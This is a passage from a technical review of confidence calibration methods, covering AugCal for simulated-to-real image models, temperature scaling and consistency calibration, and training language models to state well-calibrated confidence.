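The argument for combining the two changes starts from the calibration loss $\ell(x,y)$ on real images, which nobody can measure without labels. Let $w(x) = P_R(x)/P_S(x)$ be how much more common an image is among real images than among simulated ones. Weighting the simulated images by $w$ gives the loss on real images, and two standard inequalities then limit it:

$$\mathbb{E}_R[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_S[w\,\ell] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_S[\ell^2]} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell^2]$$

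The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their average. In the final sum, $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ measures the distance between simulated and real images, and $\mathbb{E}_S[\ell^2]$ depends only on the loss on simulated images. Augmentation that makes simulated images more like real ones reduces the first term, and training with a calibration loss reduces the second.

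Suppose 80% of simulated street scenes and 50% of real ones have dry roads, and the rest have wet roads. The weights are 0.625 for dry and 2.5 for wet. If the model's calibration loss is 0.02 on dry roads and 0.10 on wet ones, its loss on real images is 0.06. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 0.0602, but the final sum is 0.78. If augmentation makes 40% of the simulated roads look wet, the final sum falls to 0.52, although the model's loss on real images stays at 0.06 until the model is trained further.

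The final sum is at least 0.5, because $w$ averages 1 and so its square averages at least 1. The segmentation models in these experiments had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.08 on real images, so the bound cannot predict their calibration. The middle expression is tighter, and it multiplies the two terms instead of adding them. If the loss on simulated images were exactly zero, the loss on real images would also be zero, however different the images looked, and augmentation could not reduce it further. In practice some loss remains on simulated images, and the distance between the datasets can make it larger on real ones.

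The derivation also rests on several assumptions:

- The same image has the same correct label (or the same probabilities of each label) in both datasets.
- Every kind of real image has some chance of appearing among the simulated ones. Otherwise $w$ is infinite.
- Augmentation preserves labels and brings simulated images closer to real ones.
- Training brings the calibration loss on simulated images close to zero, with or without augmentation.

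The overlap assumption is doubtful for raw pixels, since a simulator may never produce an image quite like a photograph. Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked the closeness assumption with a different distance, measured between the features a trained model extracts from the two sets of images. Augmentation reduced this distance by 10% for street scenes and by 13% to 28% for objects, depending on the type of augmentation.

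### The DCA loss

For the calibration loss, AugCal mainly uses DCA, the difference between confidence and accuracy. For $n$ predictions with confidence $p_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$L_{\text{DCA}} = \Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr|$$

The DCA loss compares only average confidence with accuracy, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and half have 0.5, and 70% of each half are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the DCA loss is zero. But confidence differs from accuracy by 0.2 in each half, so the ECE is 0.2. The task loss partly corrects this, because log-loss is lowest when both halves have confidence 0.7.

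DCA also cannot separate right predictions from wrong ones by itself. A small change in the weights usually leaves $c_i$ unchanged, so DCA affects training only through the confidences. If average confidence is too high, DCA lowers the confidence of right and wrong predictions alike.

DCA also doesn't fit the bound's derivation, which needs a loss with a value for each image, such as the Brier score. DCA has a value only for a group of images. The bound further assumes that training removes the calibration loss. A calibrated model can bring DCA to zero, but its Brier score stays above zero unless it is certain and right every time, so neither loss meets both requirements. The bound is therefore a reason to try the combination, but the case for it depends on the experiments.

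### What each part contributed

In the first experiment, models learned to label every pixel of a street scene as road, pavement, car and so on. They trained on about 25,000 labelled frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* (GTAV) and on unlabelled photographs of real street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The segmentation score for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The overall score is the average over classes.

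The second experiment used VisDA, which has about 152,000 simulated and 55,000 real images of objects in 12 classes. Both experiments used the augmentation PASTA, which randomly changes the strength of an image's spatial frequencies and alters fine detail most.

All the base models already used a form of consistency training, which hides patches of a real image and trains the model to give the same labels that a slowly updated copy of the model gives for the full image. They were still overconfident. On the street scenes, the average confidence in wrong predictions was 83% for one base model and 90% for a more accurate one.

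The table separates the two changes. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. It is computed by discarding predictions from least to most confident, and it is 0 if this removes errors no faster than discarding at random and 100 if it removes every error before any correct prediction.

| Training | Street scenes: score | Street scenes: ECE | Street scenes: PRR | Objects: accuracy | Objects: ECE | Objects: PRR |
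|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.71 | 5.34% | 45.93 | 92.53% | 7.67% | 63.78 |
| Augmentation only | 67.58 | 4.30% | 48.05 | 92.69% | 9.48% | 65.68 |
| Calibration loss only | 68.70 | 4.04% | 52.52 | 91.63% | 7.30% | 66.62 |
| Both | 70.31 | 3.43% | 62.66 | 92.87% | 6.84% | 67.80 |

On street scenes, the calibration loss alone improved every measure more than augmentation alone did. Adding augmentation to the loss lowered ECE by a further 0.61 points and raised the segmentation score by 1.61. PRR, which measures ranking, gained the most from the addition, rising by 10 points, more than a uniform correction to confidence would achieve.

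The extra 0.61-point improvement in ECE is uncertain. It is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, and those standard errors measure variation between images, not between training runs. Some of the improvement may also come from better segmentation rather than better-calibrated confidence.

AugCal's overall effect on calibration is easier to isolate with HRDA, a different base method that trains the model on its own predictions for real images at two resolutions. With an older network, AugCal lowered HRDA's ECE from 3.52% to 2.55%, while the segmentation score barely changed (64.05 to 63.95). With a newer network, ECE fell from 2.86% to 2.45% and the score rose from 75.56 to 75.90. Better segmentation therefore can't account for much of the improvement in ECE. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not report HRDA's ECE with the calibration loss alone, so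 the share due to augmentation is unknown.

On objects, augmentation alone gave an ECE of 9.48%, but the standard error is 1.99 points, so the apparent large deterioration may be due to chance. Adding augmentation to the calibration loss lowered ECE by 0.46 points, more than three standard errors, and brought accuracy back to slightly above the base model's.

Even with both changes, the calibration error on objects is large. ECE was 6.84%, while a model that was right on 92% of the images and always reported 100% confidence would have an ECE of 8%. The average confidence in wrong predictions was 86%, down from 89%.

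### When the segmentation score falls

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say AugCal retains or improves performance. Their recommended combination does, but some alternatives they tested lowered the segmentation score. RandAugment applies a chain of random changes to contrast, brightness and similar properties. MDCA is a version of DCA that treats each class separately, and MbLS (margin-based label smoothing) discourages large gaps between logits. The base model in the earlier table used entropy minimization, which trains the model to make confident predictions on real images.

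| Augmentation and calibration loss | Entropy minimization: score | Entropy minimization: ECE | HRDA: score | HRDA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.71 | 5.34% | 75.56 | 2.86% |
| PASTA, DCA | 70.31 | 3.43% | 75.90 | 2.45% |
| RandAugment, DCA | 70.65 | 2.34% | 74.10 | 2.77% |
| PASTA, MDCA | 69.50 | 3.22% | 75.50 | 2.92% |
| PASTA, MbLS | 68.77 | 2.90% | 71.15 | 2.68% |

With entropy minimization, every combination helped, but the recommended one had the highest ECE of the four. With HRDA, the stronger base model, RandAugment lowered the score by 1.5 points and MbLS lowered it by 4.4, and neither improved ECE much.

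The weight $\mu$ of the calibration loss matters as well. With entropy minimization, PASTA and DCA, the results were:

| Weight $\mu$ | Segmentation score | ECE | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.72 | 2.88% | 57.06 |
| 0.5 | 69.27 | 2.71% | 60.32 |
| 1 | 70.31 | 3.43% | 62.66 |
| 5 | 66.24 | 3.55% | 62.66 |
| 20 | 55.37 | 4.17% | 63.20 |
| 100 | 27.73 | 6.06% | 54.47 |

At a weight of 100, the model segmented poorly and was worse calibrated than the base model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend a weight below 5. Increasing the weight from 0.5 to 1 raised ECE by 0.72 points, more than the 0.61 points that augmentation contributed in the earlier comparison. If part of that increase is random variation between training runs, augmentation's contribution could also be random.

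All these comparisons measured results on labelled real images. A developer with only simulated labels could not run them, so could not tell in advance which combination suits the model.

### A calibration loss on adversarial inputs

AugCal uses random perturbations. *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration* (Tomani and Buettner, 2020) combines an adversarial calibration loss with a term that encourages high entropy, meaning probabilities spread more evenly over the classes. Tomani and Buettner report well-calibrated predictions under a wide range of distribution shifts and substantially better results than earlier methods.

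The entropy term lowers confidence even without adversarial inputs. Since distribution shift usually makes networks overconfident, this term alone could improve calibration on shifted data. An improvement from the full method therefore does not show that the adversarial loss is necessary. Showing that would require a comparison with the same method without the adversarial loss.

### Temperature scaling on perturbed data

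Perturbed inputs can also help after training, when fitting the calibration correction. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) applies distortions of random type and strength to the held-out images, then fits temperature scaling and similar corrections to them. For every architecture tested, this gave a lower average ECE than fitting on clean images, both on CIFAR-10 images under geometric distortions and on corrupted ImageNet images.

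Suppose a network has 95% accuracy and 97% confidence on clean images, and 75% accuracy and 93% confidence on rotated ones. In use, three images in four are rotated. For simplicity, suppose also that the correction lowers every confidence by the same amount. A correction fitted on clean images lowers confidence by 2 points, which leaves rotated images 16 points overconfident and gives an average gap of 12 points. A correction fitted on the mixture seen in use lowers confidence by 14 points, which leaves rotated images only 4 points overconfident. This halves the average gap to 6 points but makes clean images 12 points underconfident.

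The approach failed when Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried it on simulated objects. They trained on 80% of the simulated images, fitted the temperature on the other 20% (either clean or augmented with PASTA), and tested on real photographs.

| Model | ECE | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13% | 89.5% |
| Base, temperature fitted on clean images | 8.19% | 94.0% |
| Base, temperature fitted on augmented images | 8.54% | 92.0% |
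| AugCal | 7.24% | 87.6% |
| AugCal, temperature fitted on clean images | 8.01% | 92.8% |
| AugCal, temperature fitted on augmented images | 8.02% | 92.8% |

Confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases, so the fitted temperatures must have been below 1. The models were underconfident on held-out simulated images but overconfident on real ones, so the correction moved confidence in the wrong direction. The base model's changes in ECE are within normal variation, but AugCal's ECE clearly increased, and scaling removed most of the benefit of training.

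Augmentation didn't help because the augmented images were still too easy. A perturbed validation set is useful only if the model makes mistakes on it about as often, and as confidently, as it will on the data in deployment. Artificially rotated images can stand in for images with other artificial distortions, but altered simulated images may be a poor substitute for photographs.

*Pseudo-Calibration* (2024) instead builds an artificial labelled set from the unlabelled real images, imitating their structure, and uses it to correct confidence after training. Simulated images therefore don't need to resemble real ones, but without human labels, the correction depends on how well the artificial set reproduces the model's mistakes on real images.

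### Agreement among perturbed copies as confidence

Perturbations can also replace the confidence score itself. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Calibration*, leave the model as it is, make $N$ perturbed copies $\tilde{x}_t$ of an input, and use the share of copies that receive label $k$ as the probability of that label:

$$\hat{p}_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(\tilde{x}_t) = k\bigr]$$

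If a network labels 83 of 100 copies "cat", its confidence in "cat" is 0.83.

The first test measured confidence by the agreement among a CIFAR-10 network's predictions on 100 perturbed copies of each test image. Random crops and flips of the kind used in training substantially reduced ECE. Adding mild colour changes reduced it further, to below the level reached with temperature scaling. With stronger colour changes, accuracy fell and ECE rose sharply, because the network could no longer recognize the images. Agreement is therefore a useful measure of confidence only at a suitable strength of perturbation.

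This use of perturbations could conflict with consistency training. Suppose a network changes its answer on 30% of the copies when it is wrong and on 5% when it is right. That difference helps identify mistakes, but it would disappear if consistency training eliminated every change. The CIFAR-10 network had trained on crops and flips, and agreement among them still helped, so ordinary data augmentation did not remove the difference. A loss that directly penalizes disagreement might remove more of it.

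Running the network 100 times per image takes a lot of compute, so the main version of Consistency Calibration adds random noise to the logits instead. The network runs once, and the method counts how often the predicted class stays the same across 1,000 noisy versions of the logits. This gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The table shows four of them.

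| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Consistency Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.34% | 1.38% | 0.78% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52% | 5.71% | 1.25% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.76% | 2.09% | 1.53% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.61% | 3.61% | 1.66% |

Noise on the logits, however, reveals nothing about how the network responds to changes in the image. The result depends only on the original logits, so the method is another way of rescaling them. With two classes, a gap $g$ between the logits and normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each, the expected confidence is

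$$\Phi\Bigl(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\Bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gaps of 5 and 15 give uncorrected confidences of 0.993 and almost exactly 1. Noise with $\sigma = 4$ changes them to 0.81 and 0.996, and temperature scaling with $T = 3.4$ changes them to 0.81 and 0.988. The two curves differ slightly in shape, but neither changes the ranking when there are only two classes.

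Like temperature scaling, the noisy-logit version needs labelled data to set its strength. Tao and colleagues chose the strength and type of noise that gave the lowest ECE on a validation set, which favours the method when ECE is also the main test. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, log-loss was higher than with the other corrections, which they attribute to lower confidence in correct predictions. Zero probabilities are another likely cause. A class that never ranks first in 1,000 tries gets a probability of zero, and if that class is correct, the log-loss is infinite unless the software replaces zero with a small number.

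In their results, most of the advantage of a calibration loss during training disappeared once labelled data from the same distribution were used to correct the confidence. They compared training with ordinary log-loss and with the Brier score on the same eight network designs, four on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Before correction, the average ECE was 11.2% with log-loss and 3.9% with the Brier score. After Consistency Calibration, the averages were 2.0% and 1.4%, and the Brier score gave the lower ECE in only four of the eight cases.

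## Language models that state their confidence in words

Most of the methods described so far use a model's output scores as its confidence. People who chat with a language model usually see only its text, so the model states its confidence as a written number, such as "85%", which researchers call verbalized confidence. Findings from classifiers apply only partly here, because the model writes both the answer and the confidence.

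### What changes

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a consistency loss can compare its outputs on two wordings label by label. A language model may write a different answer to each wording, and comparing its stated confidences makes sense only when the answers mean the same thing. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia in two ways and answers "Canberra" once and "Sydney" once, with confidence 0.9 both times. A loss that compared only the two numbers would be zero, but at most one of the answers can be right, so the model's average confidence is at least 40 percentage points above its accuracy.

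Free-text answers also need a grader to decide whether "J. F. Kennedy" matches "John Kennedy". Researchers use exact string matching, software that checks mathematics, or another language model. The grader's mistakes distort the calibration figures. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions and always states 0.8, but the grader rejects a tenth of its right answers. Measured accuracy is then 72%, so the model looks overconfident by 8 percentage points even though it is perfectly calibrated. Training on those grades would push its stated confidence down to 0.72.

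Models generate their confidence scores as text and tend to write only a few values. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Some responses contain no usable number.

A model's stated confidence can also differ widely from its output scores. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* compared the two on the same answers and found that ECE was 0.29 to 0.58 higher for stated confidence than for output scores in every model. A method that calibrates the scores may therefore leave the stated confidence miscalibrated.

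### Confidence under rewording

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, test whether confidence stays the same when only the wording changes and moves when the answer's meaning changes. They use three measures:

- **Robustness:** They keep the question fixed and reword the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Among the prompts that produce equivalent answers, they calculate the standard deviation of the confidences. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation.
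- **Stability:** They keep the prompt fixed, sample ten answers, and take the largest group of answers with the same meaning. Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence within that group.
- **Sensitivity:** They compare the confidence in the most common answer with the confidence in the rarest one.

In symbols, if $\Delta_i(A,B)$ is the average absolute difference in confidence between answers in groups $A$ and $B$ for question $i$, then

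$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\Delta_i(\text{commonest},\text{rarest}) - \Delta_i(\text{commonest},\text{commonest})\bigr|$$

Suppose eight of ten sampled answers are "Canberra" and two are "Sydney", all with confidence 0.9. Stability is 1 and sensitivity is 0. If the confidence in "Sydney" were 0.3, sensitivity would be 0.6.

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models from five families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They used 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, and GPT-4o judged which answers were correct and which were equivalent. The table shows results for four of the methods, averaged over the models. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. SAPLMA and P(IK) are small classifiers trained on the model's internal state, SAPLMA after the model has written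 its answer and P(IK) after it has read only the question.

| Question set and method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| SciQ, P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| SciQ, SAPLMA | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| SciQ, P(IK) | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| PopQA, stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
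| PopQA, P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| PopQA, SAPLMA | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| PopQA, P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On PopQA, stated confidence hardly changed with the wording, yet it differed from accuracy by 61 points on average, so stable confidence can be very badly calibrated in language models too. The low sensitivity suggests that confidence was stable because it responded little to what the answer said. For example, a model that always writes "95%" has perfect robustness and stability, but it is over-invariant because its confidence does not depend on the answer's content.

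Calibration and ranking metrics can look good even when confidence does not depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a method that bases its confidence only on the exact difficulty of each question. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, but its sensitivity to the answer was zero.

High sensitivity is not always good, because the measure does not account for whether confidence moved in the right direction. In the same simulation, confidence chosen at random between 0 and 1, with odds set by the question's difficulty, had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as P(True) on SciQ. A calibrated model can also have low sensitivity. If two answers each have a 30% chance of being right, it gives both a confidence of 0.3.

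The robustness test is also fairly mild, since it leaves the question unchanged and drops the prompts that lead to a different answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* kept the answers fixed, asked for the confidence again with equivalent prompts, and found an average change of between 0.043 and 0.084. Changing the prompt alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8, so a system that sent answers below 0.8 to a person would treat those answers differently.

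Deliberate attacks do more damage than ordinary rewording, so a model whose stated confidence survives rewording may still be easy to manipulate. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attackers could substantially shift stated confidence and could also change answers. Most of the mitigations tested were ineffective or counterproductive.

### Training for agreement between prompts

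The closest counterpart to classifier consistency training works on the answers. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, train a language model to give the same label to an input under 4 to 15 prompt templates, without using correct labels:

1. Record the model's prediction under each template.
2. If more than half of the predictions agree, treat the majority answer as the correct label. Otherwise skip the example.
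3. Train the model to give that label under every template, using log-loss.
4. Pull the outputs of dissenting or less confident templates towards the average output of the most confident majority templates.

They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates give the same label. If seven of ten templates give one label and three give another, agreement is $(7 \times 6 + 3 \times 2)/90$, or 0.53.

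On 11 classification datasets, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's agreement by 11.6 points and its average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 8.9 points. An older method that pulls all templates towards their shared average raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly reduced agreement. Hejabi and colleagues also ran 80 tests in which they trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another, and the full method raised F1 in 74 of them.

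Training on the majority labels alone (step 3 without step 4) produced most of the benefit, raising agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. Pulling the outputs together, the step that most resembles an ordinary consistency loss, added about half a point of F1 and did not increase agreement further.

Agreement also sometimes rose while the answers got worse. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. On WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to, agreement rose by about a point and F1 fell by 0.7. The original model's majority answers were often wrong on both datasets, and the training reinforced those errors.

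Hejabi and colleagues did not evaluate calibration, and their models choose labels without stating a confidence. There is reason to expect overconfidence, because log-loss against a majority label is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1, whether or not the label is correct. If the majority were right 60% of the time and the model fitted these labels perfectly, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 40 percentage points. Training also skips examples without a majority, which removes some of the cases where lower confidence is most appropriate.

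*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) avoids this by grading the answers. It samples several answers to a question, then rewards correct ones for agreeing with the rest and incorrect ones for disagreeing, so agreement should become a sign that an answer is right. However, the reward applies to the answers, not to a confidence that the model states in words.

### Rewarding the stated number

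The alternative is to score the written confidence directly against correctness, which turns the calibration task into reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those with high rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

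where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that the answer is right.

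Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with log-loss brings back a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, which is lower than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

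Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to recognize when it lacked information. The table compares four versions of the model, and its last three columns show results on six other question sets.

| Version | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
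|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for correctness has an ECE equal to its error rate on both kinds of data and an AUROC of 0.50, as would a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about a point. On the other question sets, accuracy did not fall, but the ECE was still high at 0.21.

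In a second experiment, on mathematics, the Brier term lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.9% against 72.7%). The separate classifier also had an ECE of 0.10 but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, so training one model both to answer and to estimate its confidence was not always best.

The trained model also reasoned about its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip this reasoning, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to add such reasoning lowered its ECE by just 0.03, from 0.37 to 0.34.

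Although it was trained without a consistency loss, the model usually stated similar confidence when it assessed the same answer several times. A stricter test adds up the model's confidence in different answers to the same question. Only one of these answers can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. For the model trained with the Brier term, totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. They exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions, though by less than for the model rewarded only for correctness. These tests repeated the same question without paraphrasing it.

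### CalibSFT

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model actually tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from three recent models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that value has expected reward $u_i$, and the average reward is $J$, then the gradient for the value's logit is

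$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a confidence of 0.3 would get a reward 0.4 above the average, but the model states it only once in 1,000 responses. The gradient is then only 0.0004, so the model is slow to learn that 0.3 is a good choice. After training with the reward that Damani and colleagues use, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

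CalibSFT, the method Wang and colleagues propose, fine-tunes the model to use a wider range of numbers before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times. If a share $s$ of those answers is right, the target confidence for one response is

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}c$$

where $c$ is again 1 or 0. With 30 right answers out of 50, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6, the model's success rate on the question. Using $s$ alone would give every answer to a question the same target, which would train the model to ignore the answer.

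Most questions are so easy or so hard for the model that 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, so CalibSFT samples an equal number of responses for each target value. As with LM-TOAST's even mix of right and wrong predictions, the training data then no longer reflect the model's true success rate, but Wang and colleagues report that calibration stayed comparable. The model learns to write the target confidence from all responses, but it learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

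The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematics sets and eight general ones. "Brier reward" is the reward from Damani and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, general | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.3 | 34.4 | 71.9 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 65.7 |
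| Reward for correctness only | 64.2 | 31.5 | 73.2 | 43.9 | 51.5 | 64.2 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5 | 14.2 | 79.9 | 46.4 | 25.5 | 61.2 |
| Brier reward | 65.3 | 14.5 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 67.2 | 8.6 | 86.3 | 45.7 | 18.2 | 71.3 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on the general questions but worsened the ranking. Following it with the Brier reward improved both. CalibSFT also lowered ECE for all four of the other reinforcement-learning methods tested, by 1 to 14 points on mathematics and 5 to 31 points on general questions, and slightly raised their accuracy. Two of those methods end with identical accuracy and ECE on the general questions, which may be a copying error.

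Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried a short warm-up on 500 examples with discussions of uncertainty written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. The warm-up improved their mathematics model's calibration on unfamiliar questions, lowering ECE from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. CalibSFT may have avoided such a loss because it trains on the model's own responses, though neither study tested this.

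Newer methods change the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence that a model states in both its reasoning and its answer. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the Brier reward with others, including one for how many questions the model can answer within a set risk of error. Removing the Brier term had little effect or helped, so it may be unnecessary when another reward also links the model's confidence to correctness.

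### Calibration as a form of self-consistency

*Position* argues that training for agreement and training for calibration belong to one family. Its general objective scores a set of related inputs and outputs together. For paraphrases, the score is 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't. For calibration, the related outputs are a model's prediction of its own success on a question and its actual record on that question:

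$$\text{score}\Bigl(q,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\Bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the stated chance of answering correctly, $a_i$ is 1 if the $i$th sampled answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the score is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If a model states 0.7 and gets four of ten answers right, the squared error between its stated confidence and its accuracy is 0.09.

This makes calibration a kind of honest self-description, but the values $a_i$ must still come from an outside source of correct answers, as *Position* acknowledges. The shared framework may help in designing training methods, but calibration training still needs labelled data.

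The paper also warns that a model can satisfy a consistency objective in unhelpful ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. It recommends combining the objective with ordinary training for helpfulness or limiting how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. It does not settle how much such training might reduce the model's capabilities.

### A consistency loss on the stated confidence itself

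As of October 2026, no published method appears to penalize a language model for stating different confidence in the same answer when a question is reworded. Pinneri and Louizos penalized similar inconsistency in guard models, but those models output a probability instead of writing one.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how consistent its own answers were. The preregistered experiment gave a negative result, and only a version devised afterwards worked better. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated odds. If a model gave the same claim a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.9 under another, someone could buy a bet on the claim from it at 0.6, sell the bet back at 0.9, and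 gain 0.3 whether or not the claim is true. In principle, such an objective could therefore penalize differences in confidence between paraphrases.

Judging by the figures from Xia and colleagues, a loss on the stated number alone would probably achieve little. When the answers are equivalent, stating the average confidence for every wording lowers the Brier score by at most the variance between wordings. On PopQA, the robustness of 0.98 means an average standard deviation of about 0.02. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the average variance is at most about half of 0.02, or 0.01. The Brier score of stated confidence was 0.59, and the gap between confidence and accuracy accounts for at least $0.61^2$, or 0.37, of it.

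This estimate applies to reworded instructions that leave the answer's meaning unchanged. Paraphrasing the question itself may shift confidence more and may also change the answer.
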